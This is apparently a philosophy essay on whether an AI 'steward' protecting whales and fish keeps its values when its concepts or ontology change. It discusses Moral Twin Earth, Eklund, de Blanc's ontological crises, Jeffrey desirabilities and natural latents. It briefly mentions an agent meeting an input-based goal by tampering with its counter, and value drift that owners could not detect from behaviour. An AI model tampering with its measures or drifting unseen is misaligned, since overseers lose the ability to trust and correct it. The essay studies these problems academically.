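In Sinclair's version, our use of "right" responds to a property C, which depends on an action's consequences. People on Moral Twin Earth are just like us inside and also use "right" to decide what to do, but their use responds to a different property, D, which depends on whether the action respects certain duties. Suppose the steward could save the whales by lying to the shipping company, and that this lie has C but not D. We say that the lie is right, and our twins say that it isn't. If each community's word refers to the property its use responds to,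 both statements are true and the two communities don't disagree.

That seems wrong, because intuitively the twins disagree with us about whether to lie. *moral twin earth* (2011) observes that we have no such intuition about water in the original Twin Earth case.

The case suggests that two people can mean the same by "right" as long as the word guides their actions in the same way, whatever causes them to use it. Sinclair concludes that relations to things outside the head do not help fix the content of moral concepts. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) describes a wider threat to naturalist moral realism, which holds that natural facts entail the moral facts. The thought experiment is supposed to show that, on these realists' theories of meaning, worlds alike in the relevant natural facts could differ in their moral facts.

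This would also help the steward, whose earlier and later selves are like the two planets. Even if the property behind its use of "best" has changed, the later steward seems to disagree with the earlier one about what is best. It has therefore changed its mind, which was impossible under the identical-role test.

Critics have attacked the inference from genuine disagreement to shared meaning. Plunkett (2013) identifies the same inference in an older example of R. M. Hare's, about people who use their word for "good" to commend those who are bold and collect a lot of scalps. Hare thought we would genuinely disagree with them, and inferred that their word and ours have the same meaning. *moral kombat* denies that this follows, because people can genuinely disagree while meaning different things by their words. For example, if the owner wants the shipping lane closed and the company wants it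 open, they are in conflict even if they share no language. Sinclair, too, explains our disagreement with the twins by our opposed attitudes.

The critics seem to be right. The intuition shows that "right" has the same use on both planets, but not that it has the same reference. Similarly, the steward's sense that it now disagrees with its earlier self is weak evidence that "best" still refers to what it used to.

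A realist can also accept the contrast with water. In *Good on Twin Earth* (2014), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that moral terms, like natural-kind terms, purport to refer and resist definition, but that the two differ in at least one crucial respect. Jackson and Pettit would say that every theory of moral language leaves open whether the twins mean what we mean, and that we have to investigate it.

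### Could another "ought" do the same work?

If concepts with the same practical role can have different references, there could be a concept, *ought-star*, that guides action exactly as *ought* does but applies to other actions. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) calls two concepts "conflicting alternatives" if they have the same normative role but ascribe different properties. He only outlines the notion of a normative role there, but in *Reply to Bykvist and Olson* (2019) he describes it in terms of guiding action and motivation.

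Suppose the steward of the next bay uses *ought-star*. Our steward knows that it ought to tell the company the truth, and its neighbour knows that one ought-star to lie. Neither is mistaken, because they are tracking different facts. Our steward can say that one ought to do what one ought to do, but its neighbour can say the same using ought-star. If our steward says that it has better reasons, the neighbour can cite better-star reasons-star. Eklund calls this situation an "alarming symmetry", a phrase he takes from Tristram McPherson. A descriptive concept wouldn't break the tie either, because someone deciding which "ought" to live by isn't asking which one has some descriptive feature.

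The puzzle depends on the shared role. A review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, the 2017 book in which Eklund introduced the puzzle, imagines a "Bad Guy" whose concepts are only the rules of a horrible game he loves. We could simply criticise his choice to play, and no obvious puzzle would arise.

Eklund thinks that many realists can accept the symmetry, since they claim only that there are objective facts about what we ought to do, and there can also be objective facts about what we ought-star to do. The symmetry is a problem for "ardent" realists, who believe that reality itself favours some actions over others. Eklund's own view may be that there is no further question about which concept to use. Sharon Street has argued similarly. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) reports that she thinks no standard independent of everyone's evaluative attitudes determines whose sense of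 "good" is better.

If Wedgwood is right that practical role fixes reference, there can't be alternative normative concepts that share the role of ours but refer to something else. Eklund doubts that role fixes reference, because prominent theories of reference for normative words also appeal to other things, such as causes or folk theories, and because it seems mysterious how a role in guiding action could pick out a property. He adds that a similar problem would remain even if Wedgwood were right. Another community might have a whole system of normative concepts that don't correspond to ours one by one but still lead to different actions. We could then ask which system to use, but we would have to use a concept from one of them to ask the question.

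This matters for testing values because a change of theory might replace the steward's *ought* with *ought-star*. The steward would still deliberate and act on its conclusions as before, and would report that it was still trying to do what it ought, so checking the concept's practical role would not reveal the replacement. If Wedgwood is right, the replacement is impossible, and a steward that starts to act differently has only changed its beliefs about what it ought to do. But the owner would see the same behaviour in either case.

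### When "cruel" applies to something new

Philosophers call concepts like *good* and *ought* thin because we use them to evaluate things without describing them in much detail. *Cruel* is a thick concept, because calling an act cruel both condemns it and describes it as causing suffering, on purpose or with indifference.

Suppose the steward has a rule against cruelty and has always applied "cruel" to acts that injure an animal's body, such as harpooning. It then learns that engine noise separates whale calves from their mothers and leaves them distressed but uninjured. If it begins to call the noise cruel, the descriptive part of its concept has widened to include distress. The evaluative part hasn't changed, since the steward still condemns cruelty.

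Whether the rule has survived depends on whether the two parts can be separated. If they can, the descriptive part raises the same questions as "fish", such as whether injury was in its core or "cruel" had covered distress all along. John McDowell and Bernard Williams doubted that the parts can be separated. On their view, someone who didn't see the point of condemning cruelty couldn't work out which new cases belong with the old ones. If they are right, the steward could say that it had learned something about cruelty, because whatever was bad about the harpoons is also bad about the noise.

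That defence is reasonable for the noise, but the steward could also use it for a change in the other direction. The shipping company might persuade it that an act is cruel only if someone enjoys the suffering. The steward would still condemn cruelty just as strongly, but it would let the ships through, because no captain enjoys distressing a whale. A stable evaluative part therefore protects the whales only if the descriptive part still covers what the ships do to them.

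### The same "good", different animals

Thin concepts leave even more open. Suppose the owner's instruction is "Do what is good", and the steward thinks the better policy here is the one that spares the most suffering. It can afford either pumps, which would spare 40 animals with gills from suffocating, or a speed limit, which would spare 15 whales from being hit. At first it believes all 100 animals can suffer equally. It might later adopt a theory of pain on which only warm-blooded animals suffer, or one on which a whale suffers four times as much as a tuna. It doesn't matter here whether either theory is true.

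| What the steward believes about suffering | Pumps | Speed limit | Judged better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the animals suffer equally | 40 | 15 | Pumps |
| Only warm-blooded animals suffer | 0 | 15 | Speed limit |
| A whale suffers four times as much | 40 | 60 | Speed limit |

As far as its practical role can show, "good" has kept its meaning in every row. The steward always intends to do what it judges better, as Wedgwood's rule requires. The steward also still accepts Jackson and Pettit's clause that inflicting suffering is bad, provided that "suffering" has not changed its meaning. But in the last two rows, 40 animals suffocate that the steward would have saved before.

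If the new theory of pain is true, the steward may well be doing the right thing, and an owner who really wanted whatever is good has no grounds for complaint. If the theory is false, somebody can still correct the steward by showing it better evidence about pain. Neither point would reassure an owner who wrote "Do what is good" because it seemed a safe way to keep the fish alive. Changes in zoology affect that instruction less than "Protect the fish" because it specifies much less about what to protect. The owner could add "and in any case protect the fish", but the steward would then need to know which animals count as fish.

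## Carrying preferences over to a new ontology

The tests so far can only be applied to a successor concept that somebody has already proposed. A procedure that takes the old preferences and the new model of the world and produces new preferences would be more useful to an agent's designer. If it worked directly on the models, perhaps nobody would first have to decide what "fish" had meant.

An agent needs a procedure for carrying its preferences over to a new ontology when it faces what de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* describes an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects of its ontology, and may not be well defined once the agent adopts a better one. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of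 atoms. It then learns quantum physics. Atoms aren't fundamental in its new model, which may not include them at all, so the agent can't make plans until it has worked out what its goal now requires.

A designer could avoid the crisis by giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. For example, the steward might want the counter on its watchtower to read 100. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we care about what happens in the world, and an input is only a proxy for that. A steward with this goal could achieve it by tampering with the counter.

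### Utilities for states, desirabilities for propositions

In standard decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The value of an act is the average utility of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) describes a common form of this view, in which the states are complete physical configurations of the universe. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must then contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. The steward's utility function would need a fish detector, and a new physics would make that detector useless because it would have no states of the old kind to apply to.

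Richard Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965, gives numbers to propositions instead. The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the different ways in which A could be true. If the cells S of a partition are possibilities of which exactly one must hold, then

des(A) = Σ P(S | A) · des(A and S), summed over the cells S.

Let A be "the shipping lane opens", and suppose the steward thinks that if it opens, there is a 30% chance that ships will hit some of the animals. The steward gives the lane with collisions a desirability of −10 and the lane without them 5. Then des(A) is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 5 = 0.5. The steward could then divide the collisions into those that kill whales, at −4, and those that kill tuna, at −16. If these are equally likely, they average −10, and des(A) is still 0.5.

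The steward can keep dividing indefinitely and never has to reach a complete description of the world. Demski thinks this makes Jeffrey's approach, which Ethan Bolker helped axiomatize, a better account of what agents do. We can start from what an agent can think about, and tables and chairs then have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from its experience.

He also argues that you can act without computing the utility of a whole history. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever push a certain button and lose 10 if you never do. A program that calculated your utility by going through the days one at a time would never finish if you never pushed the button, so no program can compute this function for every possible history. But to act, you only need a probability that you will push the button, which you can revise as the days go by.

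This helps with changes in physics. A steward that has assigned desirabilities to propositions about fish can learn quantum mechanics without having to identify the fish among the particles. It doesn't help much with the whales. Suppose the steward has numbered its animals from 1 to 100, and the whales are 81 to 100. Let E be "numbers 1 to 80 are safe" and W be "numbers 81 to 100 are safe". Before the discovery, the steward assumed that whatever kept some of the animals safe would keep them all safe, so P(W | E) was 1. It gave "E and W" a desirability of 10, so des(E) was also 10. It has now learned that pumps would save the first 80 animals but do nothing for the whales, and P(W | E) has fallen to 0.5.

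| | des(E and W) | des(E and not W) | des(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 | Not constrained | 10 |
| Afterwards, if only the 80 matter | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Afterwards, if all 100 must be safe | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Both of the later rows obey Jeffrey's formula. The old desirabilities don't favour either row, because "E and not W" used to have a probability of zero, and the formula multiplied its desirability by that probability. The steward might try to keep des(E) at 10, since that was also part of its old values. But that would still allow "E and W" to be worth 20 and "E and not W" to be worth 0.

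The problem therefore remains, but it is now about propositions. A steward that gives 10 to the sentence "the fish are safe" both before and after the change of ontology may still be valuing a different proposition. A reviewer commenting below the essay objects that Jeffrey's framework gives at best a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to explain what language the agent forms its propositions in and how it revises their desirability in light of what it observes. The reviewer also thinks that we can deal with changes of ontology without giving up utility functions, so the problem may not be a reason to prefer Jeffrey's theory.

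### Possibilities the agent had never considered

When a steward first thinks of protecting some of the animals without the others, it becomes aware of a new possibility. This is more than revising a probability because, as Block objected to Field, updating on evidence only moves probability among the possibilities an agent already has.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways in which awareness can grow, refinement and expansion. Suppose you know that tonight's film at your local cinema is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If it occurs to you that the language may be easy or difficult, you refine these possibilities by dividing each in two, and have eight. If it occurs to you instead that the film may be a drama, you expand them by adding a French drama and a German drama, and have six.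 The steward refines its old possibilities when it divides its fish into those with gills and those without.

Economists have proposed a rule for revising probabilities in such cases. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, argue that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. In Steele and Stefánsson's general statement of the rule, if A and B are basic propositions that the agent already had, can't both be true, and each had some probability, then

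P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P gives the probabilities before awareness grows and P⁺ the probabilities afterwards. Suppose that a dead animal has washed up. The steward gives a probability of 0.6 to its having died in a net and 0.4 to its having died from lack of oxygen. It then hears for the first time that ships can kill animals, and gives that explanation 0.5. By the rule, nets go down to 0.3 and lack of oxygen to 0.2, which keeps the ratio at three to two. The rule doesn't say where the 0.5 comes from. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't say where an agent's initial probabilities come from either.

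Karni and Vierø build their possibilities out of acts and consequences. A state specifies what each available act would lead to, so two acts with two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number from four to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it from four to eight, splitting each old state in two. In both cases, they derive the rule about ratios from axioms about the agent's preferences.

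One of these axioms, about values, requires the agent to rank gambles over the consequences it already knew in the same way before and after its awareness grows. So Karni and Vierø assume, rather than show, that old preferences stay the same. The axiom also applies only to consequences in both the old set and the new one, so somebody must already have decided which those are. If "the fish are safe" is the same consequence in both sets, the steward's preference for it carries over at once, but we wanted to know whether it is the same consequence. *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich 2018) raises a similar question. In Dietrich's theory, the utilities of outcomes that the change doesn't affect may only be rescaled, in the way that we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and to apply this we have to know which outcomes those are.

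Steele and Stefánsson argue that we can't in general draw that line even for probabilities. In one of their examples, your partner has told you that she is working late, and you see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to warm friendship than it did before, so the ratio can change without your being irrational. The same could happen to the steward. If it had blamed nets because the dead animal had cuts on its back, then hearing about propellers should reduce its confidence in nets more than its confidence in lack of oxygen.

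Refinement can have this effect too. Suppose you think the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, and you associate simple language with thrillers. Once it occurs to you that films differ in how difficult their language is, you should become more confident that tonight's film is a thriller.

Defenders of the rule could reply that these aren't real exceptions, because the propositions have changed. Before your friend spoke, the sentence "they are having an affair" expressed one proposition, and now that you have thought of the party it expresses another, so the rule doesn't require any ratio between old and new. This reply uses the holist's view of meaning to defend a theory of probability. Steele and Stefánsson think it is ad hoc and takes away most of the rule's interest. They say it is more natural to treat the proposition as the same throughout if we want to describe how things look to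 the agent.

They accept that the agent comes to *understand* the proposition differently. In their model, a proposition corresponds to a set of possibilities, and the set can change while the proposition stays the same. For example, "It's a thriller" used to correspond to two possibilities and now corresponds to four. They therefore treat propositions much as Jackman treats meanings, which can stay the same while their roles change. But they take for granted which new proposition is the same as the old one, and they leave open what makes it the same.

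A weaker rule would keep the old probabilities conditional on the new proposition that covers just what the agent used to regard as all the possibilities. If dramas are new to the agent, this proposition is "thriller or comedy". But in a case of refinement it covers every possibility, so the rule would leave all the old probabilities unchanged, and the simple-minded cinema owner is a counterexample to that. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the rule holds for expansion. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that a growth in awareness affects and those it doesn't, and so no general notion of a conservative change. Ratios of probabilities may well stay the same when the new idea is irrelevant to the propositions being compared.

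Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by dividing the process into two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities it is aware of, then extends its beliefs to the new set. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as Karni and Vierø's for the second. The same seems true of preferences, since the steward can't apply a rule for keeping its old utilities until it knows which possibilities in the new set are the old ones.

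An agent could also defer to what it will value when it knows more, instead of trying to keep its old values. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, recommend this for choices such as whether to have a child, where people may be unable even to list the experiences ahead. Under certain conditions, the value the agent now gives to an outcome should be the average of the values it might give it later, weighted by how likely it is to hold each. If the steward thinks there is a 70% chance that, with greater awareness, it would value the shipping lane at −10 and a 30% chance that it would value it at 5, it should now value the lane at −5.5.

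An agent should defer to its later self only if that self is more aware and hasn't changed in any way that makes it less enlightened. A steward that expects the shipping company to win it over shouldn't defer to the steward it will become, so it has to be able to tell growth in awareness from value drift. This simple formula also requires the agent to be indifferent about which of the possible values it ends up with, so it doesn't apply to a steward that wants to preserve its present ones.

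### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc calculates how closely each new state matches each old state and uses the result to translate the utilities, without asking which new possibilities are the same as the old ones.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities for moving between states under action x, and let A be the table of probabilities for each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The possible actions and readings are the same in both models because they belong to the agent's body.

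The method then has four steps.

1. Take a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state. It says how far the new state counts as each of the old ones.
2. Take another map in the opposite direction, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.
3. Adjust both maps until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible.
4. Give each new state the average utility of its old counterparts, using the probabilities in φ.

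To test the maps in step 3, we start in a new state, use φ to translate it into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and use φ⁻¹ to translate the prediction back. It should agree with what the new model predicts directly. We test the old model against the new one in the same way, and also compare the sensor readings. De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p gives the true probabilities and q the approximate ones, this is

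D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

It is zero when p and q are the same, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For two tables, we add up the divergences of their columns. The maps should make the following total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(These sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula multiplies each of them by one map too many, so that the tables no longer have matching sizes.)

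He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small improvements until no small change helped. It reached several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. The table shows that map and the utilities it gives for his goal and for another goal, standing in the old second cell.

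| New cell | Old cell it counts as | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over intact, as one would hope. The goal of standing in the second cell is harder to carry over. The old second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, but no cell in the new corridor is both. New cell 2 is one step from the left, and new cell 3 is two steps from the right. The steward's "fish" had a similar problem when "animal with gills" and "large swimmer" turned out not to cover the same animals. De Blanc's method gives full utility to cell 2 and about half to cell 3.

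That half affects the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must choose between standing in cell 3 for certain and tossing a fair coin that will put it in cell 2 or at one of the ends. The coin toss is worth 0.5 and cell 3 is worth 0.503, so the agent chooses cell 3, but the margin is so small that a slightly different map would have reversed the choice. Field's account of partial reference left open which of two things a word referred to. De Blanc's method turns a similar uncertainty into an exact exchange rate, which is more precise than the old goal justifies.

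The match is also rough in the middle. Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and moves right, which takes it to cell 4. If we make the prediction through the old model instead, cell 3 becomes old cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability, and moving right leads to old cell 3 or 4. Translating back gives a probability of only 0.36 for cell 4, against 0.50 for cell 5 and 0.14 for cell 3. De Blanc's remark that we can nearly recover the starting state by translating from one model to the other and back is true of the ends, but an agent that starts in cell 3 returns to it with a probability of only 0.276.

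### What holds the map in place

De Blanc requires that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. A state is identified by what the agent perceives there, which states lead to it, and where the agent's actions lead from it. This is very close to Harman's account, in which a concept is identified by its role in perception, inference and action. The method therefore compares roles, although it works with the states of a model rather than the meanings of words.

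The method needs something fixed outside those roles, and the shared actions and sensor readings provide it. Suppose the method could also vary which old actions and readings correspond to which new ones. Because the corridor is symmetric, the method could then match "left" in one model with "right" in the other and reverse the whole corridor. The total divergence between the models' predictions would be the same, but the agent's goal would now be at the left end. De Blanc excludes this by holding the actions and readings fixed, and he leaves it to others to say what an agent should do if someone replaces its sensors or motors.

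The anchor can also determine what the agent ends up wanting. Suppose the steward's old model has two states, "all well", with a utility of 1, and "losses", with a utility of 0. Its new model has a third state, in which the animals with gills are thriving and the whales are dying. If the steward's only instrument is the counter on the tower, which reliably shows either "100" or "fewer", it shows "fewer" in the new state, as it did in "losses". The sensor terms therefore classify the new state as "losses", with a utility of 0. If the only instrument is a trap that catches animals with gills and reports on their health, the new state gives the same reading as "all well", so its utility is 1. The steward goes on protecting the whales if it has the tower and stops if it has the trap, even if the owner gave it the same instruction in both cases.

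The total divergence is also a similarity score, and it has a common fault of such scores in that it counts a mismatch in a cell nobody cares about as heavily as a mismatch in the cell where the agent wants to stand. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says the calculations become intractable for large models, and hopes others will find something better.

### Variables that every good model must contain

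Even the best-fitting map between two ontologies is not guaranteed to match their concepts exactly. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when we can be certain that a concept in one model has an exact counterpart in another. They start from Quine's observation that two models can make the same predictions but have quite different internal structures.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, which the agent infers rather than observes directly. Alice's is Λ, and Bob's may be completely different. Two assumptions connect the two variables.

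- *Agreement*: Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Once we know its value, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.

Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if her variable meets one more condition.

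- *Redundancy*: we can work out the value of Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Redundancy is enough to make Alice's variable, Λ, a function of Bob's. If X₁ and X₂ each reveal Λ, then Λ is something they have in common. Bob's variable mediates, so it must contain everything they have in common, including Λ. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since once we know X₁, learning it again can't tell us anything more about X₂. He could equally use X₂. Alice's variable must be a function of whatever he chooses, so it must be a function of each of X₁ and X₂ separately.

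Suppose we flip a coin with an unknown bias 1,000 times, and call the first 500 flips X₁ and the other 500 X₂. If we knew the bias, the results of one set wouldn't help us predict the other, so the bias mediates between them. Each set also gives us a good estimate of the bias. The standard error of an estimate from 500 flips is at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.022, so if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each set will probably show between 68% and 72% heads. Redundancy therefore holds approximately. Bob may never have thought about biases, and may instead describe the coin by its shape and how its weight is distributed. If his description accounts for the whole connection between the two sets of flips, Alice can use it to closely approximate the bias. If she wanted a coin that lands heads at least 60% of the time, she could adopt Bob's theory and still want that.

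Wentworth and Lorell show that small failures of the conditions cause only small failures of translation. They measure both in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. In their calculation, someone who considers every bias equally likely flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The majority in the first batch can be inferred almost perfectly from the second, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Their theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

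Temperature is another of their examples, and it helps with de Blanc's agent. In a gas at equilibrium, we can measure the temperature from any moderately large portion, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about one portion by studying another some distance away. So temperature is approximately a natural latent. If the agent's classical model predicted the behaviour of such portions correctly, and its quantum model explains the connections between them, then the quantum model must contain something from which the agent can work out the temperature. The agent's goal can survive even if the new model does not represent atoms.

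This also partially answers holism. Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on its relation to two sets of observations, not on the other concepts in the agent's theory. Alice could therefore change her mind about almost everything else without affecting the guarantee, and no one needs to mark some of her inferences as analytic.

### Do the things we value meet the conditions?

Wentworth and Lorell write about concepts in general and don't discuss values. The first difficulty in applying the theorem to the steward is that it requires the old and new models to make the same predictions. The steward's models make different predictions about gills, so the theorem doesn't apply to all of its observations. Wentworth and Lorell say the theorem applies insofar as the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and we can look for two such parts.

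Suppose the number of large animals in the bay varies from year to year, and the steward counts them from the tower every morning and every evening. It was always right about how the two counts go together. Each count reveals the number of large swimmers, including whales, and that number explains why the counts agree, so it is a natural latent and will have a counterpart in the new model. Now suppose the steward also samples the bay with two traps that catch only animals with gills. It was right about how these samples go together too, and they jointly reveal the number of animals with gills, which excludes whales. Both numbers carry over perfectly, but the theorem doesn't determine which one the steward cared about, just as de Blanc's method couldn't settle the choice between the tower and the trap.

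The theorem is more useful for future changes of theory. Suppose the steward now examines animals of every sort, including gulls, and looks at the head and the tail separately. It can tell from either end alone whether an animal has gills and whether it is a large swimmer. Both concepts are therefore redundant, which is the condition a concept must meet to be a function of every mediating variable. The next theory of animals should then be able to express both, provided it agrees with the steward's predictions about heads and tails and explains how the two are connected. A steward that has decided which animals to protect could write its decision in terms like these, with some reason to expect that it could still read the decision after another theory change.

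Some things people value leave too little evidence for this. If a ship strikes a whale at night and the whale dies at once, there may be only one trace of whether it suffered, or none. A fact that we can learn from only one place isn't redundant, so a later theory could explain all the connections between our observations without including it. Protection also leaves less evidence than safety. An animal is *safe* if it comes to no harm, and observations on two different days may each show that. But the steward *protects* the animal only if it would otherwise have come to harm, and a healthy tuna may look the same whether the patrols saved it or nothing was ever going to attack it. The value we have been calling "protect the fish" may therefore carry over less reliably than the concept of a fish.

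Evaluative concepts raise a further doubt. Alice and Bob could make all the same predictions about the bay and still disagree about which policy is best, because neither of them needs the concept *best* to explain why the morning count agrees with the evening count. Something that leaves plenty of evidence, such as the number of animals alive, may well be a natural latent, but the theorem doesn't show that being best consists in it.

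Even where the conditions hold, the theorem says only that a translation exists. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, the agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words stand for which natural latents. The agent must also go on using what it has translated. If g is the function that takes each state b of the new variable to a state of the old one, the steward can define its new utilities by

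U₁(b) = U₀(g(b)),

which involves no averaging and no invented exchange rates. For this it needs to know which old variable U₀ depended on. If the steward used to give each state of the bay a utility equal to "the number of fish", it was relying on two numbers that it believed to be the same. There are now 100 large swimmers and 80 animals with gills, and each number has its own exact translation.
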